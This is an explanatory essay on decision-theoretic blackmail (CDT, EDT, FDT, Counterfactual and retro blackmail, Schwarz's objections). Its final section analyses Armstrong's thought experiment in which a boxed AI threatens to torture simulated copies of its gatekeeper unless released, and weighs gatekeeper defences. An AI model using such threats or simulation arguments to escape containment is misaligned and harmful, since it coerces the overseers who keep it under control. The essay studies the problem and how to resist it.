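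Suppose the agent follows CDT and the message has arrived. The virus is already out, and the agent can't change that now. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so the agent pays. The researcher released the virus because he foresaw this. If the agent had been one that refuses, he would have foreseen that too and not released the virus, and the agent would have lost nothing.

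As with the agent that was about to be copied, CDT gives different advice before the researcher reads the code. A builder who follows CDT should make an agent that refuses, because the builder's choice affects what the researcher will find in the code. For the same reason, an agent that follows CDT and knows somebody is about to steal its code should pay for a chance to commit itself to refusing.

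### How good the prediction has to be

Real predictors make mistakes. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how many mistakes a policy of refusal can survive. Let *a* be the probability that the researcher predicts correctly, and suppose he releases the virus whenever he predicts payment. An agent that would pay gets the message with probability *a*, so it expects to lose 100*a* million dollars. An agent that would refuse gets the message only when the researcher is wrong, so it expects to lose 150(1 − *a*) million. Refusing is the better policy when

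150(1 − *a*) < 100*a*,

which means that *a* has to be above 0.6.

| Accuracy of prediction | Expected loss of a payer ($ million) | Expected loss of a refuser ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.5 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the researcher's predictions are no better than a coin toss, so payers and refusers get the message equally often. Refusers lose more each time they get it.

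For a harm *H* and a demand *D*, the threshold is *H* ÷ (*H* + *D*), so the smaller the demand, the more accurate the prediction must be for refusal to be the better policy. The threshold would be 0.75 if the researcher asked for $50 million and 0.99 if he asked for $1.5 million. A blackmailer who predicts badly should therefore keep his demands low, because then even a target that judges whole policies does better to pay him.

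The researcher gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so even if he didn't mind risk, he should release the virus only when he is more than 60 per cent sure of payment. How sure he can be depends partly on how common refusers are. Suppose his predictions are 90 per cent accurate and 990 agents in every 1,000 would refuse. He correctly identifies nine of the ten payers, but he also mistakes 99 refusers for payers. Only nine of these 108 agents would pay, so he should leave them all alone. If nearly everybody in the population paid, the same predictions would be good enough to act on, and any refuser he mistook for a payer would suffer.

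All this assumes that a refusal costs the blackmailer something and that he hasn't already bound himself to threaten refusers too. If he has, the prediction makes no difference to what he does. (A target with a public record of refusing may also be safe from a blackmailer who can't run a copy of anyone.)

### Reasoning as if the letter had never come

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case, mechanical blackmail, to explain why a follower of FDT refuses. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running. She predicts the target's choices perfectly, and she starts the program, which sends the blackmail letter, only if she predicts that the target would pay after receiving the letter.

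Followers of CDT and EDT pay, since they see a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Fiona, Yudkowsky and Soares's follower of FDT, asks what would be true if her decision procedure, given the letter, produced each answer. If it produced "pay", the blackmailer would have predicted this and started the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it produced "refuse", the blackmailer would have predicted that too, so there would be no program and no letter, and she would lose nothing. She reasons this way even after the letter has arrived, so she refuses.

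Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the letter does affect Fiona's reasoning, though she may seem to be ignoring it. Because she has received it, she asks what to do given a letter rather than what to do without one. But she doesn't take the letter for granted when she compares the answers, since whether it comes depends on which answer she gives. They admit that she is imagining something impossible, but they think a follower of CDT does the same when he imagines refusing after a perfect predictor has predicted that he will pay.

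If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, Fiona never gets a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Someone who would pay always gets a letter, and someone who would refuse gets one 0.09 per cent of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Fiona still refuses. She refuses even after she gets a letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she will lose $1,000,000. At a slightly higher error rate she pays. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as an example, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so this is probably a typo for 0.11 per cent.) FDT therefore recommends refusing blackmail only when the prediction is accurate enough for the size of the demand.

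If the blackmailer predicts by running a copy of the target, the target may have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on FDT. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent that chooses by policy acts, in a sense, as though it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the real virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. If the copy has experiences like the agent's, the agent really can't tell. It is then in Dr. Evil's position, except that nobody is threatening the copy.

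The following calculation, which is again not from the paper, shows how that could change the decision in Counterfactual Blackmail. Suppose the agent follows CDT, would care about the original's money even if it were the copy, and expects the original to pay. If it is the original, it loses $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. If it is the copy, its answer has a causal effect on the researcher. If it pays, he releases the virus, which costs the original $100 million, and if it refuses, he leaves the original alone. Let *c* be the agent's credence that it is the copy. Paying costs $100 million in either case, and refusing costs 150(1 − *c*) million dollars on average, so the agent should refuse if *c* is above one third. INDIFFERENCE makes *c* one half, so the agent should refuse. If it expects the original to refuse, it has even more reason to refuse, because the researcher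 would then never send a real message and the reader would have to be the copy.

So an agent can refuse even if it follows CDT, the theory that was supposed to make it an easy victim. The argument fails if the copy cares only about its own simulated bank balance. It also fails if the researcher predicts the answer without running anything that has experiences, because then the agent can't be a copy.

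### Paying for good news

EDT has a weakness of its own, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with Evidential Blackmail. The same kind of agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is rumoured to be involved in a scandal. It thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher can predict the agent's actions and finds out whether there will be a scandal. He then sends a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. He honestly explains all this in the message but doesn't reveal which case is true.

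An agent that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying would be better news, so it pays. But paying has no effect on whether the scandal happens. The researcher hasn't threatened to do anything and has no power over the scandal, so this isn't a threat by Schelling's definition.

An agent that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 per cent of the time, and never when there is one. The message is good news for this agent, but it loses an average of $99.6 million in payments, plus $0.6 million from scandals. An agent that would refuse loses only the $0.6 million. It gets the message only when there is a scandal, so the message is terrible news, but paying wouldn't improve its situation.

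Followers of CDT refuse because paying has no effect on the scandal. Followers of FDT refuse because their answer affects whether the message comes but not whether there is a scandal. But in Counterfactual Blackmail, the answer determines whether the researcher releases the virus. Yudkowsky and Soares think a decision theory has to respect this difference. They complain that both correlations count as reasons to act under EDT, and neither does under CDT.

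Some defenders of EDT say that a person who knows her own motives well enough learns nothing more from her action, so she won't be tempted to choose an act for the news it brings. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this defence in a version of the case where the letter asks for $1,000 and termites could do $1,000,000 of damage. They argue that self-knowledge doesn't help there, because even if the follower of EDT knows perfectly well that she is going to pay, the letter still guarantees that anyone who refuses has termites.

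Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that exploits EDT in a similar way. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. So a follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. Meacham notes that, before hearing the predictions, the follower of EDT would bind herself to bet on the Yankees if she could. By the figures above, she would also bind herself to refuse in Evidential Blackmail if she could do so before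 the message came.

### A copy taken too early

Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail shows that a follower of CDT may decline to bind itself to refuse even when it has the chance, so it may not get the protection that early binding seemed to offer. The virus and the sums of money are as before, but the researcher now has the agent's *original* source code. The agent can rewrite itself after he has taken the code but before he decides whether to release the virus, and he knows it will have this opportunity. To predict whether it would pay, he therefore has to work out whether an agent with that original code would use the opportunity to bind itself to refuse.

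If the agent would bind itself, the researcher will see this in the code and leave the agent alone. But an agent that follows CDT reasons that the researcher's choice depends on what his instance of the original code does, which the agent can't causally affect. If the instance binds itself, the agent is safe whether or not it binds itself too. If the instance doesn't, the researcher will release the virus, and the agent will be better off free to pay. Binding itself therefore can't help the agent and may harm it, so it leaves its program unchanged. The instance reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus.

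An agent that follows CDT might even pay to avoid being patched to refuse blackmail. Suppose it is sure that the instance won't bind itself. It then expects to lose $100 million without the patch and $150 million with it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it could be willing to pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

Choosing whole policies by their causal effects solves Counterfactual Blackmail but not this problem, because no policy the agent adopts now has any causal effect on the old code. Meacham makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if she predicts that the agent will leave a second box containing a thousand. If she makes the prediction before the agent is born, he can't affect it by binding himself, so even a follower of CDT who can bind himself at any time will take both boxes and get only the thousand.

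An FDT agent reasons that the instance is running the same procedure and will reach the same conclusion. If the agent binds itself, so does the instance, and the researcher leaves the agent alone. A CDT agent could reach this result too if it thought it might be the researcher's instance, because binding itself could then causally prevent the blackmail. The one-third threshold from the earlier calculation would apply again, but Soares and Fallenstein's agent is sure that it is not the instance.

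### The victim who could pay one dollar

The philosopher Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues against refusing in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a victim who has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and who can prevent that by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will refuse, but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse can be blackmailed. The victim is also certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone from blackmail in future. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for this victim, who already has been.

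In a 2022 comment on Schwarz's post, a defender of FDT objected that the theory doesn't always recommend refusal here. If some blackmailers send letters regardless of what they predict, a follower of FDT will pay a small enough demand. That is right. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and someone who would pay always gets a letter. If one refuser in 100,000 also gets a letter, refusing costs $10 on average, and a follower of FDT should pay the dollar. She should refuse only if the error rate is below one in a million. This makes FDT's advice much less strange for any blackmail a real person is likely to face. But Schwarz replied that FDT still recommends accepting ruin if the prediction is reliable enough, and that his objection to FDT is about that case.

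Another defender, whose argument a reader quoted to Schwarz, said that the victim shouldn't assume he is real. The person reading the letter could be the actual victim or only the hypothetical one in the blackmailer's reasoning, and his own decision settles which. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His answer seems right if the blackmailer has studied the victim's character or made notes about him. If she has run a conscious copy of him, he can't be so sure, and the defender's argument becomes the ordinary one about self-locating belief. Refusing might then save somebody else from blackmail, which gives the victim a reason to refuse if he cares about that person.

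Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Suppose the blackmailer's error rate is one in ten million, and ten million people could each be blackmailed. If they would all pay, they lose $10 million in total. If they would all refuse, one of them loses $1 million and the others lose nothing. The group does better by refusing, but among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose $1 million.

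Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent should consider both the threats it would avoid and how it would handle the ones it received. He also grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But he thinks a better test of a theory of rational choice is how well it does across many decision problems, however they arose. He admits that he can't prove this, and that neither side can refute the other's judgement about the $1 victim from neutral premises. The engineer's measure is the one that matters to a threatener deciding whom to target, because he wants to know what his victims would do, not whether doing it would be rational.

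Even an engineer might have reason to avoid FDT, because somebody could punish agents that follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every theory is vulnerable to this. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. The problem of the blackmailer who predicts is fair by this standard, since she cares only whether the target pays, not why. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. One difficulty is that somebody could have a copy of Fiona and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona would always be punished and others might not be, although the punishment depends only on what people do. Schwarz thinks the notion of fairness is tailored to FDT. A follower of CDT could say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because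 the outcome depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

Schwarz also worries that FDT makes an agent responsible for too much. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT it seems he should have children and be miserable, while a follower of CDT would decline. Defenders answer that the father's choice can't have been the same, since the father's own existence didn't depend on it as the son's does, or that the comparison gives the follower of FDT a worse problem to begin with. Schwarz replies that the man needs only some reason to believe that the choices were the same. The dispute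 is hard to settle while FDT lacks a precise account of when two procedures count as the same.

Schwarz has a further worry about FDT's impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, he points out, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT allowed the same, every act would have every consequence. He wonders why a follower of FDT doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays", an ordinary claim that could have been true. He also rejects the charge that CDT relies on impossible suppositions. When its followers imagine acting differently, he thinks, they also imagine their decision procedures producing a different output.

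### Pride instead of a new theory

Schwarz thinks a simpler way to design an agent that refuses blackmail is to change what it cares about. If a man would rather bring his blackmailer down with him than submit to her, refusing is the better choice by his own standards, even once the letter has arrived. He will therefore refuse even if he follows CDT, and a blackmailer who knows what he is like will leave him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have protected people this way, by giving them pride and a taste for revenge.

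In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent would refuse if it minded giving in as much as losing more than $50 million on top of the payment. If it had felt this way from the start, its pride would be part of its original code, so it would also be safe from retro blackmail. Schwarz's victim, who is asked for only $1, would have to find humiliation almost as bad as ruin to refuse.

The defender who raised the matter of small demands also objected that this confuses goals with strategies. If we may change an agent's goals whenever its decision theory gives bad results, we can no longer tell good theories from bad ones. This is a reasonable objection for someone who wants to know which theory is correct, though it matters less to someone who only wants to be safe from blackmail.

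Pride has a practical drawback, though. Fiona refuses only when the blackmailer predicts well enough, while a man who hates giving in will also refuse a blackmailer who can't predict at all and threatens everybody. In the earlier table, when the prediction is no better than a coin toss, he loses $75 million on average by refusing, instead of the $50 million he would lose by paying. An agent that follows CDT also can't always give itself the right kind of pride, because if somebody has already taken its code, acquiring pride looks as useless to it as any other way of binding itself.

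### Is the fault in the theory or in the lack of a lock?

A defender of CDT can say that the agent in Counterfactual Blackmail is unlucky rather than irrational. It would have bound itself if it could, and then it would have been safe. Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne offered a defence of this kind for a different problem, which Meacham calls Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half as big as the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the others, taking any particular piece makes her better off. So she takes them all and ends up with −9.

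Arntzenius and his colleagues say that this doesn't show a flaw in Eve's decision theory. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. Meacham turns this idea into his Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. By this principle, the fact that followers of CDT pay in Counterfactual Blackmail would be no objection to CDT. Retro blackmail would still be an objection, because there the agent has the chance to bind itself and turns it down.

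Meacham rejects the principle. An agent with a lock available faces a different decision problem from one without it, so the fact that she would have done well with a lock shows only that she would have done well in a different situation. She would also do better if she knew everything, but that doesn't excuse a theory for giving bad results to people who don't. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but some theories do avoid these results without it. He constructs one, called cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the outset. It scores each complete strategy by adding up the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent would initially have thought each one under that strategy. She then does what the best strategy prescribes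 for her present situation, which in Counterfactual Blackmail is to refuse.

One objection is that an agent should rely on what she believes now, not on what she believed at the start. Meacham replies that the strategy already reflects what she has learned, since it can prescribe different acts for different situations. He thinks it begs the question to insist that she must also evaluate the strategy by her current beliefs. He acknowledges that his theory has awkward results. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar if she didn't drink, but she expects to drink. According to the theory, she should go, because going and not drinking is the best strategy. Someone who plans to refuse blackmail has the same problem if she is likely to lose her nerve. A good predictor will foresee that she would pay, however firmly she has resolved not to, and will therefore threaten her.

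*Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, a survey by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, examines whether a rational agent can stick to a plan against her present preferences. Andreou considers some arguments for judging ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and then defending acts that result from a beneficial way of deliberating. FDT's followers give a similar argument for refusing the blackmailer even when they have the letter in hand.

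*Decision theory and metaphysics*, a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes treating the practical advice of FDT and similar theories as a theory of commitments. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who can bind herself to refuse before a blackmailer makes his prediction should do so. She could cover all such cases by resolving now to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. If she keeps this resolution, she will refuse a blackmailer who predicts well, just as Fiona does. She need not claim that refusing is rational once the letter has arrived, or that the letter would never have come if she had chosen differently. She could even agree with Schwarz that paying would then be the best act, and still be glad to be someone who refuses.

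This removes much of the disagreement about the $1 victim, but it gives up part of what Yudkowsky and Soares want to defend, which is that a follower of FDT needs no earlier commitment. On the commitment reading, a victim who never thought about blackmail before the letter came has no resolution to keep and may as well pay. The series goes beyond commitments. It argues that the full theory makes sense only if some metaphysical claims are true, and then defends those claims.

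The two readings can lead to different results in retro blackmail. A resolution made today has no causal effect on a copy made yesterday, so an agent that cares only about the causal effects of committing has no reason to commit against a blackmailer who already has its code. This makes little difference for people, since nobody has copied them, but a computer program may have been copied many times before it first considers whether to commit.

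## The boxed AI that simulates its gatekeeper

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a human researcher threatens an artificial agent. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reversed the roles in a thought experiment he posted on LessWrong on 2 February 2010. Dave is the gatekeeper of an AI in a "box", where it can only compute and exchange text with him unless he releases it. He has just refused again to release it and is about to leave when it makes a last attempt to persuade him.

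The AI first tells its gatekeeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It then says it will put the copies in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, replicate everything he has experienced since, and torture only those who decide not to let it out. Finally it asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

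The opening threat works only if Dave cares what happens to simulations. If he doesn't, he can ignore it, and several people who commented on the post said that they would. The second message changes the setup so that each copy suffers for its own refusal and no copy can tell that it is a copy. With the third, the AI threatens Dave himself. Even if he doesn't care what happens to a simulation, he does care whether he is a copy about to be tortured.

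The argument that you might be the simulation appears in Elga's paper about Dr. Evil, which is several years older than Armstrong's post and which one of the commenters brought up. The wiki article *Roko's basilisk* nevertheless credits the post with introducing it. Armstrong's main change was to make the threatener the machine that runs the copies, so Dave can switch off both at once.

A copy of Dave would read the same words as the real Dave, so he can't use the threat's future tense to work out which one he is. One commenter was nevertheless sure of being outside the box, because the AI had said that it *would* create copies and was still waiting for an answer, so no copies could exist yet. Whether the AI makes the copies before or after the real Dave answers still matters. Except where stated, what follows assumes that the copies are already running.

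### Why a million copies seem to be enough

Let *T* be how bad the torture would be for Dave, *L* how bad he thinks it would be if the AI got out, and *N* the number of copies. The table shows what he expects to lose if he accepts INDIFFERENCE and follows CDT.

| Number of copies | Refusing | Releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* ÷ 2 | *L* ÷ 2 |
| 1,000,000 | almost *T* | about *L* ÷ 1,000,000 |

Raising the number of copies from one to a million only about doubles the expected harm from refusing. Its main effect is to make the expected harm from releasing the AI look tiny, because Dave is now nearly certain that the AI he would release is simulated. He should let it out unless he thinks its escape would be a million times as bad as a thousand years of torture.

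If Dave follows EDT or FDT, he has to count *L* in full, as the fanatical Dr. Evil did. He should then release the AI only if, roughly, *T* is greater than *L*, and adding copies makes almost no difference. This matters even if Dave isn't a fanatic, as long as he cares what happens to the rest of humanity.

If Dave also cares about every copy as much as himself, the number of copies matters again, because his loss from refusing is then a million times *T*. One commenter replied that if the copies matter morally, they should also get a vote. Each of them has Dave's values, so if he would accept torture to keep a dangerous AI in its box, so would they. This is a good answer to the worry that he is sacrificing them against their will, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks total suffering matters whether or not the victims accept it.

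### What a copy's answer can do

Many commenters argued that Dave may as well refuse, because if he is a copy in the box, his answer releases nothing, and if he is outside, the AI can't hurt him. A copy indeed can't release the AI, but that is a reason for it to comply. The AI has promised to torture any copy that refuses, so a copy can save itself by agreeing, and this does no damage because the gate it opens is simulated.

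The reply would work for a follower of CDT if the AI decided whether to torture the copies based on what the real Dave does. Dave could then answer as if he were certainly the original, and only concern for the copies could persuade him to give in.

A better version of the argument is that the AI has no need to make the copies. The real Dave can't see inside the box, so the AI could tell him about the copies without making any. Armstrong seems to have expected this objection, because he added a note asking readers to consider an AI that Dave knows to be trustworthy from its design.

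Suppose instead that Dave doesn't know whether the AI is telling the truth, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is. INDIFFERENCE allows him to assign 99 per cent probability to the AI bluffing and his being the only Dave. His chance of being a copy stays just below 1 per cent whether the AI claims to have made a thousand copies or a billion. If he follows CDT, he should then release the AI only if the torture would be at least about 99 times as bad as its escape.

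This depends on whether a world is more likely to be the actual one if it contains more observers in one's own situation, which INDIFFERENCE doesn't settle. Some people think so. If Dave agrees, a million copies raise his credence from 1 per cent to about 99.99 per cent, so the AI gains by exaggerating the number of copies.

If the AI is designed to be honest, Dave has reason to believe its threat of torture, but he also has a strong reason to keep it boxed. One commenter pointed out that a perfectly honest AI with good intentions could just have promised to behave well. If Dave would believe such a promise and the AI threatens him instead, the threat is evidence of bad intentions, and he should raise his estimate of *L*.

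A few people tried to find a test that would show Dave whether he is in the simulation. One suggestion was to challenge the AI to hurt him physically for a minute, by some means that it couldn't use on a man outside, and to promise to release it if it succeeded and delete it if it failed. But an AI that wants to keep the real Dave in doubt must give the copies the same experiences as him until they answer. It can't hurt the real Dave, so it won't hurt the copies, and all of them will see the test fail. For the same reason, Dave can't infer from not having been tortured yet that he is outside.

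### Data and computing power

The AI has talked to Dave only through a text terminal. One commenter wrote that reconstructing a man's mind from a little small talk would be like compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. This is a strong objection to the story as told, because without a scan of Dave's brain or something equally informative, the AI couldn't know what he had for breakfast or how the room looks to him.

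The AI might not need an accurate copy, because it could invent a gatekeeper with a made-up childhood and office, who would have nothing to compare them with. Dave can't rule out that he is this invented person. But INDIFFERENCE doesn't apply if the real gatekeeper's experiences are different from his, so his doubt is only the ordinary philosophical worry that one might be a brain in a vat. A commenter jokingly compared this to a person who threatens to *imagine* your life, including the moment when you decide whether to give him $100, and to imagine you being tortured if you don't, which would persuade nobody to pay.

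The AI would also need enormous computing power. A thousand years is about 32 billion seconds, so if the real Dave takes ten seconds to cut the power after refusing, the AI has to run each of its several million copies more than three billion times faster than real life to finish the torture in time. One commenter proposed a variant in which a copy that refuses will suffer only for the few subjective days before the gatekeeper destroys the hardware. That threat might still be enough to frighten him.

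An exact copy of Dave sees what the real Dave sees, so the hardware specifications it remembers are the real ones, even though the AI supplies everything it sees. If these show that the box is far too small to run the copies, the copies probably don't exist, and the AI is less likely to be able to carry out its threat. This may not settle the matter, because the AI could threaten to torture the copies later, if it ever escapes by some other route and gets more powerful machines.

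### Torture that is already over

Some people who feel sorry for the copies would rescue them by cutting the AI's power. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, pointed out that the AI could remove this option. It could say that it will already have tortured or spared the copies by the time the real Dave decides, depending on what its simulation of him did.

A follower of CDT who is sure that he is the original has no reason to give in to this. Nothing he does can help the copies now, and switching off the AI at least stops it from doing the same again, as someone replied to Wei Dai. Followers of EDT and FDT are more vulnerable, because they treat the copies' answers as tied to their own. If Dave agrees, the copies will have agreed too and the AI will have spared them. So if he cares enough about their suffering, he has a reason to let the AI out, even though whatever happened to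 them is already over. This reverses the earlier blackmail cases, where the victim was vulnerable if she followed CDT and protected if she followed FDT.

He gets this protection only if he knows that he is the original. If he might be a copy, the torture may not be over for *him*.

### Always pressing reset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on FDT, replied to Armstrong that he always presses the "Reset" button in situations like this and will therefore never find himself in one. He later explained that an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that he would switch it off at once, so it has no reason to make the threat or carry it out. He wasn't proposing to reset the AI in time to rescue the copies, and he accepted Wei Dai's point that it might already have tortured them.

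This applies the general argument for refusing a blackmailer who predicts the answer, and usefully adds a penalty for a failed threat by having Dave reset the AI. Unlike Soares and Fallenstein's researcher, the boxed AI would lose nothing if Dave merely said no, and it could try something else the next day.

Whether the AI should make the threat depends on what happens if Dave refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that freedom is worth 100 to the AI, staying switched on in the box is worth 20 because it may find another way out, and being reset is worth nothing. If a refusal leaves it switched on in the box, the AI should make the threat as long as there is any chance that Dave will give in. If a refusal means a reset, it should make the threat only if it thinks Dave is more than 20 per cent likely to give in.

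The deterrent disappears if the AI expects a reset anyway. An AI that will be wiped on Friday risks nothing by threatening Dave on Thursday evening, however well it knows him. It still has no reason to make the threat if it is certain that he will refuse.

### Finding out and following through

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the AI knows what he would do. But if the AI can only find out by running a conscious copy of him and showing it the threat, then somebody does find himself in this situation, and he has every reason to think he is Yudkowsky. The reset policy keeps the threat away from the original by having a copy face it first.

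What happens to that copy depends on why the AI runs the simulation. In a prediction run, the AI simulates Dave for long enough to get his answer. In a punishment run, it tortures a copy that has refused. A prediction run gives the AI information it can use and takes little computing, since one copy living through five minutes is enough. Simulating a million copies for a thousand years each would take about a hundred trillion times as much computing, if every simulated minute takes the same amount. The AI would already have Dave's answer by then, so the torture would give it no new information. One commenter argued that the AI would do better to use the computing to plan its next attempt.

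An AI that acts only on what it stands to gain may well simulate a gatekeeper like Yudkowsky to predict his response. Because he refuses such threats, it has no reason to then punish a copy of him for a thousand years. The copy used for the prediction may still go through five minutes of fear and then be deleted.

The policy works only if the copy sticks to it. Suppose Dave has always meant to refuse. If the AI predicts perfectly, he should conclude on reading a threat that he is the copy. If he cares only about himself, he will now be tempted to agree, since he has no gate to open and agreeing may spare him torture. If he agrees, the AI learns that the threat works and sends it to the real Dave, who reasons the same way and lets it out. A copy's answer in a prediction run can therefore lead to the AI's release.

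As in Counterfactual Blackmail, this gives even a follower of CDT a reason to refuse, provided he cares about the world outside. Here he must also allow for the chance *r* that the AI tortures a copy that refuses. If Dave agrees, the loss is *L* whether he is the original or the copy. If he refuses, he risks *r* × *T* at most. So he should refuse if

*L* > *r* × *T*.

If the AI's escape would be as bad as the torture, this holds whenever he isn't certain of being punished. If *r* is one in a thousand, it holds even when the torture is several hundred times as bad as the escape.

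The AI would like its copies to expect punishment. Dave has reason to think *r* is small because carrying out the threat would waste computing, but this reasoning fails if the AI has committed in advance to punishing every refusal, whether or not it gains by doing so. An AI might also predict Dave's choice without simulating him, which is fairly easy to do with someone who has announced on a public website that he always presses reset.

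An AI that can run millions of accurate copies of its gatekeeper could also try a different message on each until one persuaded a copy to open the box. That message might be a sad story or a cure for cancer instead of a threat, so a policy of refusing threats wouldn't protect against it. If Dave notices that he is about to open the box, he should suspect that the AI chose its words to make him do so.

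### People who are only similar

A commenter raised a problem for Yudkowsky's policy, which is that the AI could simulate many people who are very like him but wouldn't press the button. The commenter thought this wouldn't make Yudkowsky himself likely to be in the box, since he *would* press it, but that it "could still get ugly". His resolve protects him and his exact copies, but not people who share most of his memories and lack that resolve. If he cares about them, the AI can still try to pressure him by threatening them.

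Near copies also make the AI a worse predictor. Suppose it can build only approximate Daves, and three in ten of them give in. With the figures above, a threat is worth making if it has a 20 per cent chance of success, so the AI will threaten the real Dave even if he is certain to refuse. The AI will lose by doing so, but Dave will still have to face the threat. He also has to be sure that he would refuse. Most people have never faced a threat of torture, and someone who only hopes that he would press the button is in much the same position as someone who wouldn't.

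### Torture whatever the answer

In another comment's variant, the AI says that if the gatekeeper refuses, it will simulate several million thinking beings, put each of them in a conversation like the gatekeeper's, and torture them all whatever they answer. The beings needn't be exact copies of the gatekeeper or even resemble him, and could belong to another species.

If you refuse after reading this message, the real gatekeeper has refused too, because you are either the gatekeeper or a simulation that exists only because he refused. There are millions of simulated beings in your situation and only one real gatekeeper, so you are almost certainly simulated and about to be tortured. If you agree, the real gatekeeper may have agreed too, in which case the AI never made the simulations and you are safe. Agreeing is better news, so a follower of EDT should agree.

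A selfish follower of CDT won't give in. A simulated being can't save itself by agreeing, and the real gatekeeper was never in danger, so neither of them gains anything. A selfish follower of FDT also refuses if the beings reason nothing like the gatekeeper, since his answer then has no connection with theirs. For a selfish gatekeeper, this is close to Evidential Blackmail, where the victim pays for good news. But here the AI will create the beings if the gatekeeper refuses, so if he cares about their suffering, he has an ordinary causal reason to give in.

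The argument doesn't depend on the simulated beings having anything in common with the gatekeeper except their situation, as a calculation that isn't in the comment shows. Suppose there would be a million simulated beings and that everyone, including the real gatekeeper, answers by tossing a fair coin. Someone who agrees should then be two thirds confident that he is safe, while someone who refuses has about two chances in a million of being safe, so agreeing is still much better news.

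But this result depends on giving the world with the simulations the same initial probability as the world without them. If Dave instead thinks a world is more likely because it contains more observers, he should conclude that he is almost certainly simulated whichever answer he gives. His chance of being safe is then the same for both answers, so he has no selfish reason to comply, even though the same assumption made a probable bluff so dangerous in the original version.

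### Defensive simulations

One commenter proposed countering the AI's threat with "defensive simulations", which might make Dave glad to refuse. Dave resolves that once he has built a superintelligent AI of his own, he will ask it to colonise space and use a good part of a galaxy's resources to simulate people in exactly his current situation. Every simulated person who keeps the AI in its box gets a surprise party, followed by a blissful existence. The boxed AI has only as much computing power as fits in about a cubic metre, so anyone reading its message is far more likely to be in a friendly simulation than in one of the AI's.

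This resembles Dr. Evil's side of the brain race, except that Evil's brains were due for torture if they surrendered and these copies get a reward if they refuse. Let *M* be the number of defensive copies and *B* how good the reward is. Leaving aside the loss from the AI's escape, a selfish Dave should refuse if

*M* × *B* > *N* × *T*.

If a thousand years of torture is a thousand times as bad as the reward is good, he needs a billion defensive copies to outweigh the AI's million. The commenter conceded that the scheme wouldn't help people who think suffering matters far more than happiness.

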